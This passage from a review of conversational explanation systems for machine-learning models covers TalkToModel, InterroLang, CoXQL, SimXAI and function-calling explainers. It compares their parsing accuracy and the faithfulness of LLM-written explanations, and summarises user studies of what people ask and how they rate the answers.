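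The program then runs the query on the data and the model being explained. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group with their original BMI and for 69.9% with the higher BMI. The program fills in each operation's template with its results and joins the templates into one reply. The reply repeats both conditions, an age above 30 and a BMI raised by 10, so users can check whether the system understood the question.

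### Choosing the most faithful explanation

The answer so far needed only predictions. The user then asks how important BMI is for the same group, which calls for a feature attribution, and different methods can give different rankings. TalkToModel computes five, one with SHAP and four with different settings of LIME, and picks the one that scores highest on

faithfulness = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(K)

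D(k) is the average change in the model's predicted probability when the program adds small random amounts to the k features that the explanation ranks highest. K is half the number of features, rounded down. Changing the features that matter should change the prediction most.

Suppose a loan model has four features, so K is 2. One explanation ranks income first and debt second, while another ranks age first and income second. The table gives made-up changes in the prediction.

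| Explanation's ranking | Change from disturbing its top feature | Change from disturbing its top two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Age, income | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The program would use the ranking that starts with income. If two scores are within 0.01 of each other, it chooses the explanation that changes less when the input changes slightly.

In the diabetes conversation, BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among the eight features, and the reply calls it "highly important". When the user asks which two features matter more "for these people", the parser uses an operation that looks up the patients selected last. The answer is glucose and the pedigree function, a score for family history of diabetes.

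Slack and colleagues checked their selection method with a separate measure of how far predictions move when the important features change. On the diabetes data, their method scored 0.107, compared with 0.083 for SHAP, the best single method. But this measure is very close to the one the program uses to select explanations, so a good result was likely. The faithfulness score depends only on the order of the features, so an explanation that ranked income first but had it pushing the prediction the wrong way would score as well as a correct one. The program also selects only the best of five candidates, all of which could be poor.

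### How often the parser was right

To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid online workers to rephrase them. After removing bad rewrites, they had between 146 and about 200 questions per dataset. The table shows how often each parser produced exactly the right query. GPT-Neo and GPT-J are general language models that saw a few examples with each question instead of being trained on the task. Their rows give the best result for each dataset. The nearest-neighbour method reuses the query of the most similar training question.

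| Parser | German credit | COMPAS (reoffending) | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 16.5% | 21.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 27.5% | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 26.5% | 32.9% | 37.9% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 40.0% | 42.5% | 44.7% |
| T5 Small | 50.5% | 59.6% | 66.8% |
| T5 Base | 61.0% | 54.1% | 73.2% |
| T5 Large | 63.5% | 66.4% | 76.8% |

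Even the smallest T5 beat GPT-J, which is about a hundred times larger, so training on the task mattered more than size. But the best parser, T5 Large, still got a quarter to more than a third of the questions wrong. It did worst on questions that combined operations in ways missing from its training examples, scoring 44.6% on German credit, 24.1% on COMPAS and 51.2% on diabetes. Handling such combinations is the main reason to use a query language instead of a fixed list of questions.

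Requiring an exact match is strict, because two different queries can give the same answer. But a wrong query is hard to notice, because the grammar rules out malformed queries and a misunderstanding is therefore more likely to produce a correct answer to a different question than an error message. If the parser drops "older than 30", the user gets accurate figures for all patients, and only the wording of the reply shows the mistake. Slack and colleagues report that the system failed to resolve only six of over 1,000 messages in the user evaluation. However, participants were working through set questions, and a misread question may not count as unresolved.

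The language can express a wide range of questions. Slack and colleagues checked it against a bank of typical questions about AI systems from an earlier interview study with designers of AI products. They set aside questions about social context, such as how other people use the results, and found that their grammar could express 30 of the remaining 31. But the system may not answer all of these questions well. For "Why is this instance not predicted to be Q?", the query retrieves the features that matter for class Q, although Miller's work suggests that the user wants to know what separates Q from the actual prediction. For a question about the system's overall logic, the query returns a ranking of features and a list of which ones interact.

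The templates also limit what a reply can explain. The user in the diabetes conversation asks what kinds of patients the model gets wrong, and the program answers with rules found by training a small decision tree on the errors. According to one rule, the model is wrong about 100% of patients with a BMI of at most 26.95 and glucose above 180.5. The reply includes the group's size, two patients, but the templates provide no way to add that this is too few to support a general rule. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to query could give people without technical training "a false sense of trust".

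### InterroLang: from tables to text

TalkToModel's operations assume that the data are a table. An operation such as raising a person's age by ten years can't be applied to a tweet, so questions about models that read text need different operations. *INTERROLANG*, by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, keeps TalkToModel's structure of parser, execution and reply, and adapts it to three language models of the kind that preceded ChatGPT. One detects offensive tweets, one answers yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and one labels what a speaker is doing in a conversation, such as asking or promising.

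Their feature attributions score words or sentences instead of columns. A separate language model, Polyjuice, writes the counterfactuals, which are rewritten texts that change the prediction. They also added adversarial examples, which are small edits meant to cause a mistake, and operations that find similar training texts or list common keywords. Users can also enter their own texts.

Some of these additions weaken the link between the answer and the model being explained. InterroLang always uses the same attribution method, so it has no equivalent of TalkToModel's faithfulness check. It finds similar training texts by comparing their meaning, because calculating which texts influenced the model would take too long. Polyjuice often failed to find any rewrite that changed the prediction. A program can try different numbers in a table until the prediction changes, but a rewritten sentence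 also has to make sense.

The biggest departure is the free-text rationale, a short justification in ordinary language. Feldhus and colleagues gave a second language model the text and the explained model's prediction, and asked it to explain the prediction. For a tweet labelled offensive, it might point to insults about someone's body. That is a plausible reason, but the second model has no access to how the first one reached its decision, so it could give the same rationale even if the explained model had based its prediction on a politician's name.

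Feldhus and colleagues also replaced the parser. Their new parser first identifies the operation the user wants, then picks out details such as the number of the text. It adapts BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. They tested it on questions that participants typed in their user study.

| Parser | Yes-or-no questions | Offensive tweets | Conversation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 34.0% | 30.3% | 32.5% |
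| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 72.5% | 67.1% | 70.4% |
| FLAN-T5 Base | 74.2% | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| Adapted BERT | 79.3% | 84.3% | 83.9% |

These scores are higher than TalkToModel's, but the questions and operations differ, so the scores don't show that this parser is better at the same task.

### Better parsers, same fixed operations

Larger language models improved parsing further. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,179 questions paired with queries, covering 31 operations. Its best parser used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for nearest neighbour. The parser first chooses the operation, then is given detailed examples for that operation only, and finally checks its query against a template and the user's words. Without the final check, accuracy with the same model was 68.1%.

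Questions with several details remained difficult. None of the parsers, including the best one, gave the right query for "Top 3 important features for id 3!" Some named an attribution method although the user had not asked for one, and others got the number of features wrong. The dataset also leaves out questions that chain several operations, on which TalkToModel's parser did worst, so 93.8% probably overstates how well the same parser would do in a free conversation.

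Wang and colleagues kept a fixed set of operations because they wanted answers to be as faithful as possible and did not think a language model writing freely could achieve this. When an operation examines the explained model and a template reports the result, the reply cannot contain an invented number. The drawback is that the system cannot answer some questions and occasionally gives an accurate answer to a question the user did not ask.

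Feldhus and colleagues had already proposed a looser design that kept the computations. Each operation would become a function that a language model could call on its own while managing the rest of the conversation. The heart-disease explainer described earlier, in which GPT-4 Turbo calls DiCE, works this way.

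## Dialogue systems built on large language models

Bhattacharya and colleagues built a chatbot to explain predictions of heart-disease risk. It uses GPT-4 Turbo, which requests counterfactuals from DiCE rather than working them out itself. This technique, known as function calling, replaces TalkToModel's special query language and trained parser with a general language model and a list of ordinary program functions.

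The made-up lender can show the steps. Suppose the refused applicant asks, "Would it have helped if I'd owed only 10,000?"

1. The program sends the language model her question, the conversation so far and a list of functions. Each entry gives a function's name, a sentence about when to use it, and the arguments it needs.
2. The language model picks a function. An attribution would rank her features, and a counterfactual search would look for a change on its own. She has proposed a change herself, so the right choice is the what-if function.
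3. The language model fills in the arguments. Her question supplies the debt and the earlier conversation supplies her application number, so the call might read "what_if(id=17, debt=10)".
4. An ordinary program changes the debt in a copy of her application and runs the explained model on it. The score is 2.0, which is just enough for approval.

The content of the answer comes from the computed result, not from the language model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) takes this approach to reduce the risk of fabricated explanations. Some systems then return the result to the language model, which rewords it. Others insert it into a fixed template without sending it to the language model.

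### The Explainability Assistant

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes the Explainability Assistant, a system that uses fixed templates. It explains a decision tree that predicts heart disease from 13 features, such as blood pressure and maximum heart rate. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design to explain forecasts of an office building's electricity use. Switching between the two tasks required new data, function descriptions and instructions, but no retraining of the language model.

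The heart-disease version has twenty functions. Some provide SHAP attributions, DiCE counterfactuals and what-if analysis. Others look up a patient's record, report the tree's accuracy, find patients it misclassified, or count the patients in a subgroup. The functions can be very simple. Krjutškov's (2025) master's thesis on the first version includes the code that explains a single prediction. The code looks up the case by number, computes the SHAP values, sorts them by size and puts the table after a fixed sentence. If the number doesn't exist, it reports that instead.

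The language model must reply in a format with two fields, one listing the function calls and the other describing in ordinary language what the system is about to do. If a user asks what the tree predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most, the language model puts "predict(patient_id=42)" and "feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)" in the first field. In the second, it writes that the assistant will retrieve the prediction and the SHAP attributions. The program then runs both functions and shows the user the description, the calls and the results. On later turns, the language model receives the user's earlier questions and its own earlier calls, but still no results.

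Barbu and colleagues chose this design mainly to keep patient data away from the companies that run the language models. It also prevents the language model from misreporting a result, and the visible calls let users check how the system interpreted their question.

The drawback is that the language model does not have the results, so it cannot interpret them. For example, if the user asks what would happen if "the top one" were lower, the model cannot tell which feature came first in the SHAP table. One participant in the user study observed that the assistant tended to give a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor.

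### How well language models choose functions

Krjutškov and colleagues report that the assistant, using its best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned 94% of questions about electricity use into the right calls. They compare this with 76.8% for TalkToModel, a figure that comes from different questions about different data. Krjutškov's thesis allows a closer comparison, because Krjutškov also adapted TalkToModel to the electricity data. That version got 63% of 65 questions right.

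The 94% may overstate how well the system would do with real users, because language models wrote 80 of the 100 test questions, though people corrected them. On the 20 questions that Krjutškov wrote by hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90%, but the other three language models scored 55% to 70%. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but function calling seems to clearly beat the older parser only when the language model is good enough.

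Barbu and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 343 conversational turns about heart disease. They wrote some by hand, had Claude Opus 4.7 produce more on the same pattern, and reviewed and corrected the results. For 97 turns, the right response is to call no function, for example because the user has not said which patient she means. The table shows how often each language model made exactly the right calls, or correctly made none.

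| Language model | All 343 turns | Required detail missing (34 turns) | Request conflicts with the conversation (15) | Detail carried over from earlier (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, mixture of experts | 89.8% | 91.2% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 4, dense | 89.5% | 91.2% | 20.0% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9% | 82.4% | 13.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 61.8% | 53.3% | 73.7% |
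| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 64.7% | 40.0% | 63.2% |

The two versions of Gemma 4 have almost the same overall score but make different mistakes. The dense version is good at identifying which patient "her" refers to, but it usually guesses when a request contradicts the conversation. The mixture-of-experts version, which uses only part of its network at a time, is more cautious and sometimes fails to run a function when it should. Barbu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in their user study because its service was more stable, although it handled only two of the 15 conflicting requests correctly. Several of the six models are small, fast versions of larger ones, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

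Some of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. When nobody had named a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it. The user then gets an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's prediction, and can detect the error only from the patient number in the displayed call. Telling the language model not to make up values does not reliably prevent this. Krjutškov's prompt included that instruction, and one call still contained an infinite upper limit on temperature that nobody had asked for.

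Several language models also treated questions about treatment, prognosis or referral as requests for data, and ran a series of explanation functions on the patient's data. A doctor who asks whether to refer someone and receives SHAP scores could easily take them as a medical recommendation, but the tree only predicts whether the patient has heart disease. Kimi K2.5 once called a function that did not exist, which is less dangerous because the program has nothing to run.

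### When the language model words the result

In *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes the final answer. It first decides whether the question needs a function. If not, it answers from its own knowledge. Otherwise it picks one of 11 functions, searches the conversation for any missing arguments and asks the user for those it can't find. After the function runs, the model receives the output and writes a reply.

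To test this last step, Nguyen and colleagues wrote out the correct function output for 71 questions and checked whether the replies preserved it. The replies were faithful to the output 93.6% of the time for a model that classifies text sentiment and 91.5% for one that predicts heart rate. In the conversations these questions came from, the system had picked the right function for 92.5% and 96% of the questions, respectively. If the two kinds of error are independent, the system would get both steps right about 87% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues stress that even a faithful reply can mislead if the explanation method is misleading.

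A language model also judged the replies, and it agreed with the human annotator about 90% of the time. But more than 90% of the replies were faithful, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed about as often. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that language models are worse at verifying numbers than at judging broad qualities of a text.

In a user study, Nguyen and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's parser and templates with SimXAI and left its explanation methods unchanged. Thirty people used both versions to answer multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model. They got 92.1% right with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original, and they needed fewer messages with SimXAI. The gain must come from the conversational part of the system, but SimXAI both interprets questions better and words the answers differently, so the study doesn't show how much each difference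 contributed. A third version with function calling and fixed templates would have separated the two effects.

### Where false statements enter

A reply can be wrong because the language model chose the wrong function or argument, and fixed templates don't prevent either error. If a user asks what mattered most for patient 42, for example, the language model might pick the function that ranks features across all patients. That ranking is accurate for the patients as a whole but may be wrong for patient 42. Passing the wrong patient number to the function has a similar effect.

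Other errors arise only when a language model writes about the result. In an example from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model turned a table of SHAP values for a student into prose. The table gave 4 as the value for how often the student went out, but the language model wrote 5. It also reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the order of two features.

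A language model can also invent a cause for a prediction. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about loan applicants, employees and students. For a third of the secondary-school students predicted to fail, the three features with the largest SHAP values all pushed towards passing. The prompt asked for an explanation of the bad outcome, and two of the language models gave one by describing strengths as weaknesses. For example, they described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past".

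Finally, the language model can answer from general knowledge. GPT-4o mini told some students in poor health that their health could affect their concentration and performance at school. That may be true, but the explained model did not use health, and the prompt included this fact. SimXAI carries the same risk because it can answer without using a function. If the loan applicant asks whether being self-employed counted against her, SimXAI could describe how lenders usually view self-employment, even though this lender's model doesn't use that feature.

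### How often generated explanations are wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues gave each language model the three most important features, with their SHAP values, for each of 400 people. A separate language model extracted the claims from each resulting explanation, and a program compared them with the original data. The researchers checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. The table shows how often the explanations correctly stated a feature's value, the direction of its effect and its place in the ranking.

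| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The weaker language models copied most values correctly but often got the direction of their effect wrong. In 86% of these direction errors, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In one dataset, for example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, and a reader would have no reason to doubt its explanation that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

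These errors affected women more than men. More women than men in that dataset had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The errors depended on experience, not gender, so withholding gender from the model would not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups.

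He and Martens tried to correct such errors automatically. One language model writes an explanation of the four most important features, and another extracts the value, direction and rank stated for each. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and the first model revises its explanation. In the best setup, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of checking and revision reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90%. The check covers only value, direction and rank, so an explanation could pass it and still give a reason that nothing in a SHAP table supports, such as that experience matters because it shows commitment.

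### Twenty people compare templates with generated replies

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues tested how readers perceive replies written by a large language model. They took 20 turns from real conversations about loan decisions and diabetes risk, in which the original system had answered from templates. One of OpenAI's GPT-4 models wrote an alternative answer for each turn, using the same explanation and conversation history. Five turns covered each of four types of explanation: SHAP attributions, counterfactuals, similar cases and background knowledge about the subject.

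Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5 on four measures. They judged whether an answer fitted the conversation (coherence), seemed believable (plausibility), helped them understand the decision (usefulness), and matched the information provided (factual correctness). Not everyone rated every turn.

| Measure | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
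|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all types | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts and laypeople both found the generated answers much more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Experts rated the generated answers as less accurate than the templates, while laypeople saw no significant difference. The two groups gave the generated answers almost the same accuracy score overall, although Feustel and colleagues had expected experts to rate them lower. The groups disagreed more about the templates, which laypeople rated as less accurate than experts did, even though the templates reported the computed explanations. Some of the templates were technical and awkwardly worded, so laypeople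 may have mistaken clumsy writing for inaccuracy.

The SHAP answers were the exception, because experts rated the generated ones far lower than laypeople did. Feustel and colleagues had flipped the direction of the bars in the SHAP charts to make them easier to read. The prompt described this change, but the language model sometimes interpreted the bars the usual way and reversed their meaning. Laypeople still tended to prefer its SHAP answers to the template answers.

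The accuracy ratings are an unreliable count of errors. Agreement about factual correctness was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though Feustel and colleagues used only the three most consistent raters in each group. A technical fault also hid the SHAP charts from some participants. The study is better evidence of how persuasive the wording is, and it suggests that users cannot be relied on to notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

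### What a good answer requires

The linguist Alexander Berman, who worked on the unstated premises described earlier, studied how people explain their judgements to each other. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) starts from four norms of cooperative conversation proposed by the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers should be relevant, say enough but not too much, say only what they have evidence for, and be clear.

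An answer can be faithful and still violate these norms. One of Berman's examples is a loan refusal by a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. Nobody could use an exact explanation, which would report that 88 of the 100 trees voted against the applicant and then go through the conditions in each one.

An answer can also be clear and convincing without explaining the decision. Berman imagines a man called Oliver, whose claim for sickness benefit is turned down on the grounds that he could do a different job. The real reason is that the caseworker suspects him of fraud because of where he lives. The stated reason is an argument for the decision but did not cause it, and Oliver cannot contest the real reason because he doesn't know it. A language model that supplies a merely plausible cause for a prediction leaves the user in the same position.

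Asking a language model to explain its own earlier claims doesn't avoid this problem. Berman points out that the model has no record of the inferences behind those claims, so it constructs a reason that sounds likely. In the conversations he analysed, people sometimes admitted that they could not answer a question, or corrected a false assumption in it. A dialogue explainer should do the same. If an applicant asks why her savings counted against her when they helped, it should tell her that they helped instead of looking for a reason why they hurt.

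The unstated premises that keep answers short can also mislead. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' loan data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but it sounds like a reason to refuse a loan, so even an answer that only named this feature would give the wrong impression. To avoid this, Berman generates short explanations from models simple enough to guarantee that the listener's likely inferences are correct. His method works for generalised linear models, which combine features by adding up weighted values, much as the made-up lender does. Orthopaedic surgeons at a design workshop found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. The method does not extend to neural networks or random forests, and Berman lists rigidity among the limitations of his dialogue framework.

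Fixed templates serve people poorly if they cannot interpret the output. In *NEURON* (2026), explanations written by a language model for clinicians scored 0.793 on a measure of how well they helped readers make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.270 for raw SHAP values. They also covered 94% of what SHAP identified as driving the predictions, but that figure does not show whether they correctly described each factor as raising or lowering the prediction. With the better language models, the risk of reversing a factor's direction is now fairly small.

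Relying on generated prose alone still seems unwise for a loan refusal or a diagnosis, because the remaining errors are likely to sound reasonable. Showing the computed result next to the prose would let users check the numbers, and an automatic check could catch reversed directions. Neither would catch a function call about the wrong patient, so the system should also state whose prediction it is explaining. Accuracy can matter less where little is at stake. Berman suggests that someone learning a language may benefit more from a convincing argument for using one idiom over another than from an accurate account of the AI's choice.

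## Interviews, ratings and records of users' questions

Several of the researchers who built TalkToModel also asked practitioners what they wanted from explanations. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports half-hour interviews with 26 people who already used explanation methods at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used these methods on models that diagnose diseases ranging from diabetes to rare cancers. The other 12 were policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. The interviewees normally looked at the five to eight features with the highest scores. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but nobody understood the inner workings of any other method, so most relied on scores without understanding how they were calculated.

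All 26 interviewees liked getting some idea of how deep learning models work, and 21 liked seeing whether a feature counted for or against an outcome. But 25 disliked being unable to have a conversation about an explanation, 24 disliked being unable to follow it up, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. When the interviewers asked what would make explanations comfortable to use every day, 24 brought up dialogue themselves, and one of the other two chose it when the interviewers offered it as an option.

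Many interviewees imagined questioning a model as they would question "another colleague" about a diagnosis or a risk assessment. They expected it to explain how to read an answer and how certain the answer was, and to remember what they had already discussed. Lakkaraju and colleagues add that users could hold the model accountable by asking for its reasons. A dialogue explainer can give reasons, but nobody can hold it responsible if they are false.

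Some of what people wanted has little to do with conversation. Twenty-four people wanted to stop learning and writing commands to generate explanations, but an explanation dashboard would also free them from that. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method, which any interface could do. Twenty-three wanted to ask follow-up questions in context, which is a better argument for dialogue. Twenty-four wanted the system to tell them how accurate its explanation was, and one of them worried about both relying on a wrong explanation and ignoring a right one.

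Lakkaraju and colleagues drew five principles from the interviews and their own views. An interactive explainer should:

1. turn a continuing series of requests into suitable explanations;
2. give informative answers that fit the context;
3. say how confident it is in an explanation;
4. reduce or remove the need to write code;
5. take the earlier conversation into account.

They illustrate these principles with an imagined exchange about a model that predicts lung cancer. The explainer says that the model rated a group of older women as high risk mostly because they smoked, but also because they lived in large cities. When the user is surprised about the cities, the explainer reports that changing this feature can flip 4 of the 15 predictions. This answers her doubt well because it gives her a new fact about the model and lets her see that the other 11 predictions did not depend on cities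 alone. TalkToModel follows the third principle only partly. It computes a faithfulness score to choose between explanations, but its published sample conversation does not include the score.

### TalkToModel against a dashboard

Slack and colleagues let people try the kind of tool the interviewees had hoped for. The researchers recruited 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists, dentists and medical scribes, through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants. All but two had done no more with machine learning than read articles about it. Slack and colleagues also recruited 13 machine learning professionals from mailing lists and chat channels.

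Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes. They used TalkToModel for five and explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard, for five similar ones, after a tutorial on each tool. The order of the tools and questions was random. One question asked whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. Participants could answer "could not determine", although both tools provided all the answers. The last row of the table is the product of the first two rows.

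| | Healthcare workers: dashboard | Healthcare workers: TalkToModel | Professionals: dashboard | Professionals: TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Right, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Right, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

TalkToModel was also about twice as fast, with a median of 76.3 seconds per question against 158.8 for the dashboard.

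Nearly half of the mistakes people made with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer these, participants had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. With TalkToModel, they could type roughly the question they had just read. The professionals did no better with the dashboard than the healthcare workers, so the difficulty seems to have been finding the information rather than understanding it.

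Participants could use the tool throughout, so the scores measure how well they could look things up. Someone who asks TalkToModel whether glucose matters more than age for one patient, and copies the reply, gets the question right but may still have no idea what the model would predict for the next patient. To test whether participants could predict the model's output, Slack and colleagues would have had to take the tools away and ask about new cases.

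Slack and colleagues also asked participants to compare the two tools on a seven-point scale, and counted everyone above the midpoint as preferring TalkToModel. Among healthcare workers, 82.2% found TalkToModel easier, 84.4% felt faster with it, 77.7% felt more confident in their answers, and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it in future. The paper's abstract describes the last figure as a preference over "existing systems", but the participants had compared it with only one dashboard. Of the 13 professionals, 11 (84.6%) found TalkToModel easier.

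Only seven of the 13 professionals said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel, although the group had made no mistakes on the questions they answered with it. One said they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds. Another praised TalkToModel because "it feels like one is talking to a human", which may make it more enjoyable to use but has no bearing on whether its answers are right. A study that measured only preference or only performance would have missed that the two can differ, even within one small group.

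### What people ask when they can ask anything

In that experiment, the researchers chose the questions. For *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) put a chatbot online and recorded what people typed. The chatbot, dr_ant, explained a random forest that estimates a person's chance of surviving the sinking of the *Titanic*. Users could enter details such as their age, gender and ticket class, or choose one of two ready-made passengers. The chatbot could chart how changing a feature affected a prediction or how much each feature contributed to it, but people could also ask for things it could not do.

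Over two weeks, Kuźba and Biecek collected 621 relevant conversations of at least three messages, with 5,675 messages in total. They grouped similar questions by hand and counted how many conversations contained each kind.

| Kind of question | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is my chance so low? | 73 |
| What if | What if I'm older? | 72 |
| What the chatbot knows | What do you know about me? | 57 |
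| The data | How many women survived? | 54 |
| Importance of features | Does gender influence the survival chance? | 31 |
| How to improve the result | What should I do to survive? | 24 |
| Comparison of groups | Which class has the highest survival chance? | 22 |
| Best and worst cases | Who is most likely to survive? | 20 |
| The model itself | How accurate is it? | 14 |
| Contrast between two people | Why do their predictions differ? | 1 |

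The chatbot had a button suggesting the question "What do you know about me?" but did not prompt users' other questions, although some users may have got ideas from a demonstration.

Even "why" questions occurred in only about 12% of the conversations. Many of the other messages probably gave details about the passenger or asked for a prediction. Some users compared passengers by asking for one prediction after another with different details, so the table understates how often people explored alternatives. Users also asked about nationality, race and income, which the model did not use. A truthful answer to these questions has to correct the user's assumption that the model used this information.

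Miller's view that explanations are contrastive is compatible with finding only one contrastive question because, as he notes, people often leave the alternative unspoken. "Why is my chance so low?" implies a comparison with some higher chance, and Kuźba and Biecek often saw implicit comparisons such as "what about Jack". The interface also affects what people ask. In a planning task that Valmeekam and colleagues set for 35 people, the system let participants ask why it had not suggested their own plan. Thirty-two of them asked for some explanation, and most asked for a contrastive one.

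Kuźba and Biecek found most of their users in the data science community, which may be why so many asked about the data. The users also had nothing at stake. Someone refused a loan would probably ask how to get a better result more often than a user playing a Titanic passenger.

Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Conversational review-based explanations for recommender systems*, showed 20 people six recommended hotels and a chat box for asking about the reasons for the recommendations. A hidden researcher answered with help from a program that drew on guests' reviews. Participants asked 81 questions, most often about a fact concerning one hotel, such as whether it had a pool (29 questions). In another 14, they asked why a hotel was their top recommendation. Nobody asked a what-if question or asked how accurate the system was.

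*Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews* (Hernandez Bocanegra, 2022) reports the same pattern in a larger collection of 1,806 questions, which 298 people typed to an automatic version. Only 24 concerned the system itself, such as its algorithm or the information it used. This count excludes questions about why the system recommended a particular hotel, which she classified separately.

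Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler suggest that the recommendations looked sensible enough to raise no suspicion, that a hotel matters less than a loan or a diagnosis, and that people care more about other guests' opinions than about how the system works. If the first reason is right, it is a problem for any system that gives explanations only when asked, because users would be least likely to examine its output when that output seemed convincing, even if it was wrong.

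Users' ratings of the hotel answers also tracked the quality of those answers only loosely. Users of the automatic version rated the helpfulness of its answers at 3.58 out of 5 on average. Hernandez Bocanegra reviewed the answers that users had called unhelpful, and 34% of them seemed to be reasonable replies to the question. Some complaints were fair. In the earlier study, one person wrote "That doesn't answer my question" after asking whether a hotel had upgraded its internet service since some of the reviews and being told the percentage of guests who had commented positively on the wi-fi.

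### Accepting a prediction and liking an explanation

The beer-classifying dialogue game described earlier let users accept or reject the prediction at the end. In the pilot study in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, Stepin and colleagues collected 60 dialogues: 37 about beer, 14 about a basketball player's position and nine about thyroid disease. Some people took part in more than one. Users asked for an explanation in 57 of the dialogues and made 331 requests in all. They often wanted a definition of a feature or the range of numbers behind a word such as "low", because they knew nothing about the data beforehand.

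The program offered 76 counterfactuals, and users asked for an alternative to nearly half of them. Stepin and colleagues conclude that the explanation a program ranks highest may not be the one a user finds most relevant. That is plausible, but some users may have asked because they were curious about what the next button would do, not because they were dissatisfied. The count also doesn't show that the alternatives helped. One participant asked for a second explanation of why a beer was not a pilsner and found nothing new in it.

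Users accepted the prediction in almost all the dialogues. Stepin and colleagues had chosen one example for each of the three subjects, and the model's prediction was right every time, so a user who believed everything would have scored as well as one who examined the reasons carefully. This is more worrying for the basketball model, which was right about only 54% of players in testing. The dialogue gave users no way to ask about accuracy, and one person who had talked to the beer classifier listed that among the questions they would have liked to ask.

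The written comments suggest that users were convinced for different reasons. One user, who knew nothing about basketball, accepted the basketball prediction after asking further questions. Another wrote that "the system had the numbers, so I believed it from start to finish". A third felt that the system had a certain authority but that it "did not teach me about how these predictions are actually computed". This last user distinguished being persuaded from being informed, a difference that a count of accepted predictions cannot measure.

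Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to tell how many people would have accepted the predictions after reading one fixed explanation. In an experiment with 162 people, Hernandez Bocanegra had some explore the reasons for hotel recommendations through a chatbot and others through links and buttons. Within each format, some had many options for looking further into the arguments and others had few. People with more options rated the explanations and the recommender more highly. She had expected the chatbot to score higher overall because it let people ask a wider range of questions in their own words, but it did not score significantly better than the links and buttons.

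This is the most direct evidence here on whether people value conversation itself or just the chance to find out more, and it favours the second. A study of this size could miss a moderate difference between the two formats, so they may not be equally good. All the outcomes were users' opinions, even "transparency", which meant that users felt they understood why the system had recommended a hotel. The higher ratings could therefore reflect better understanding or an illusion of explanatory depth.

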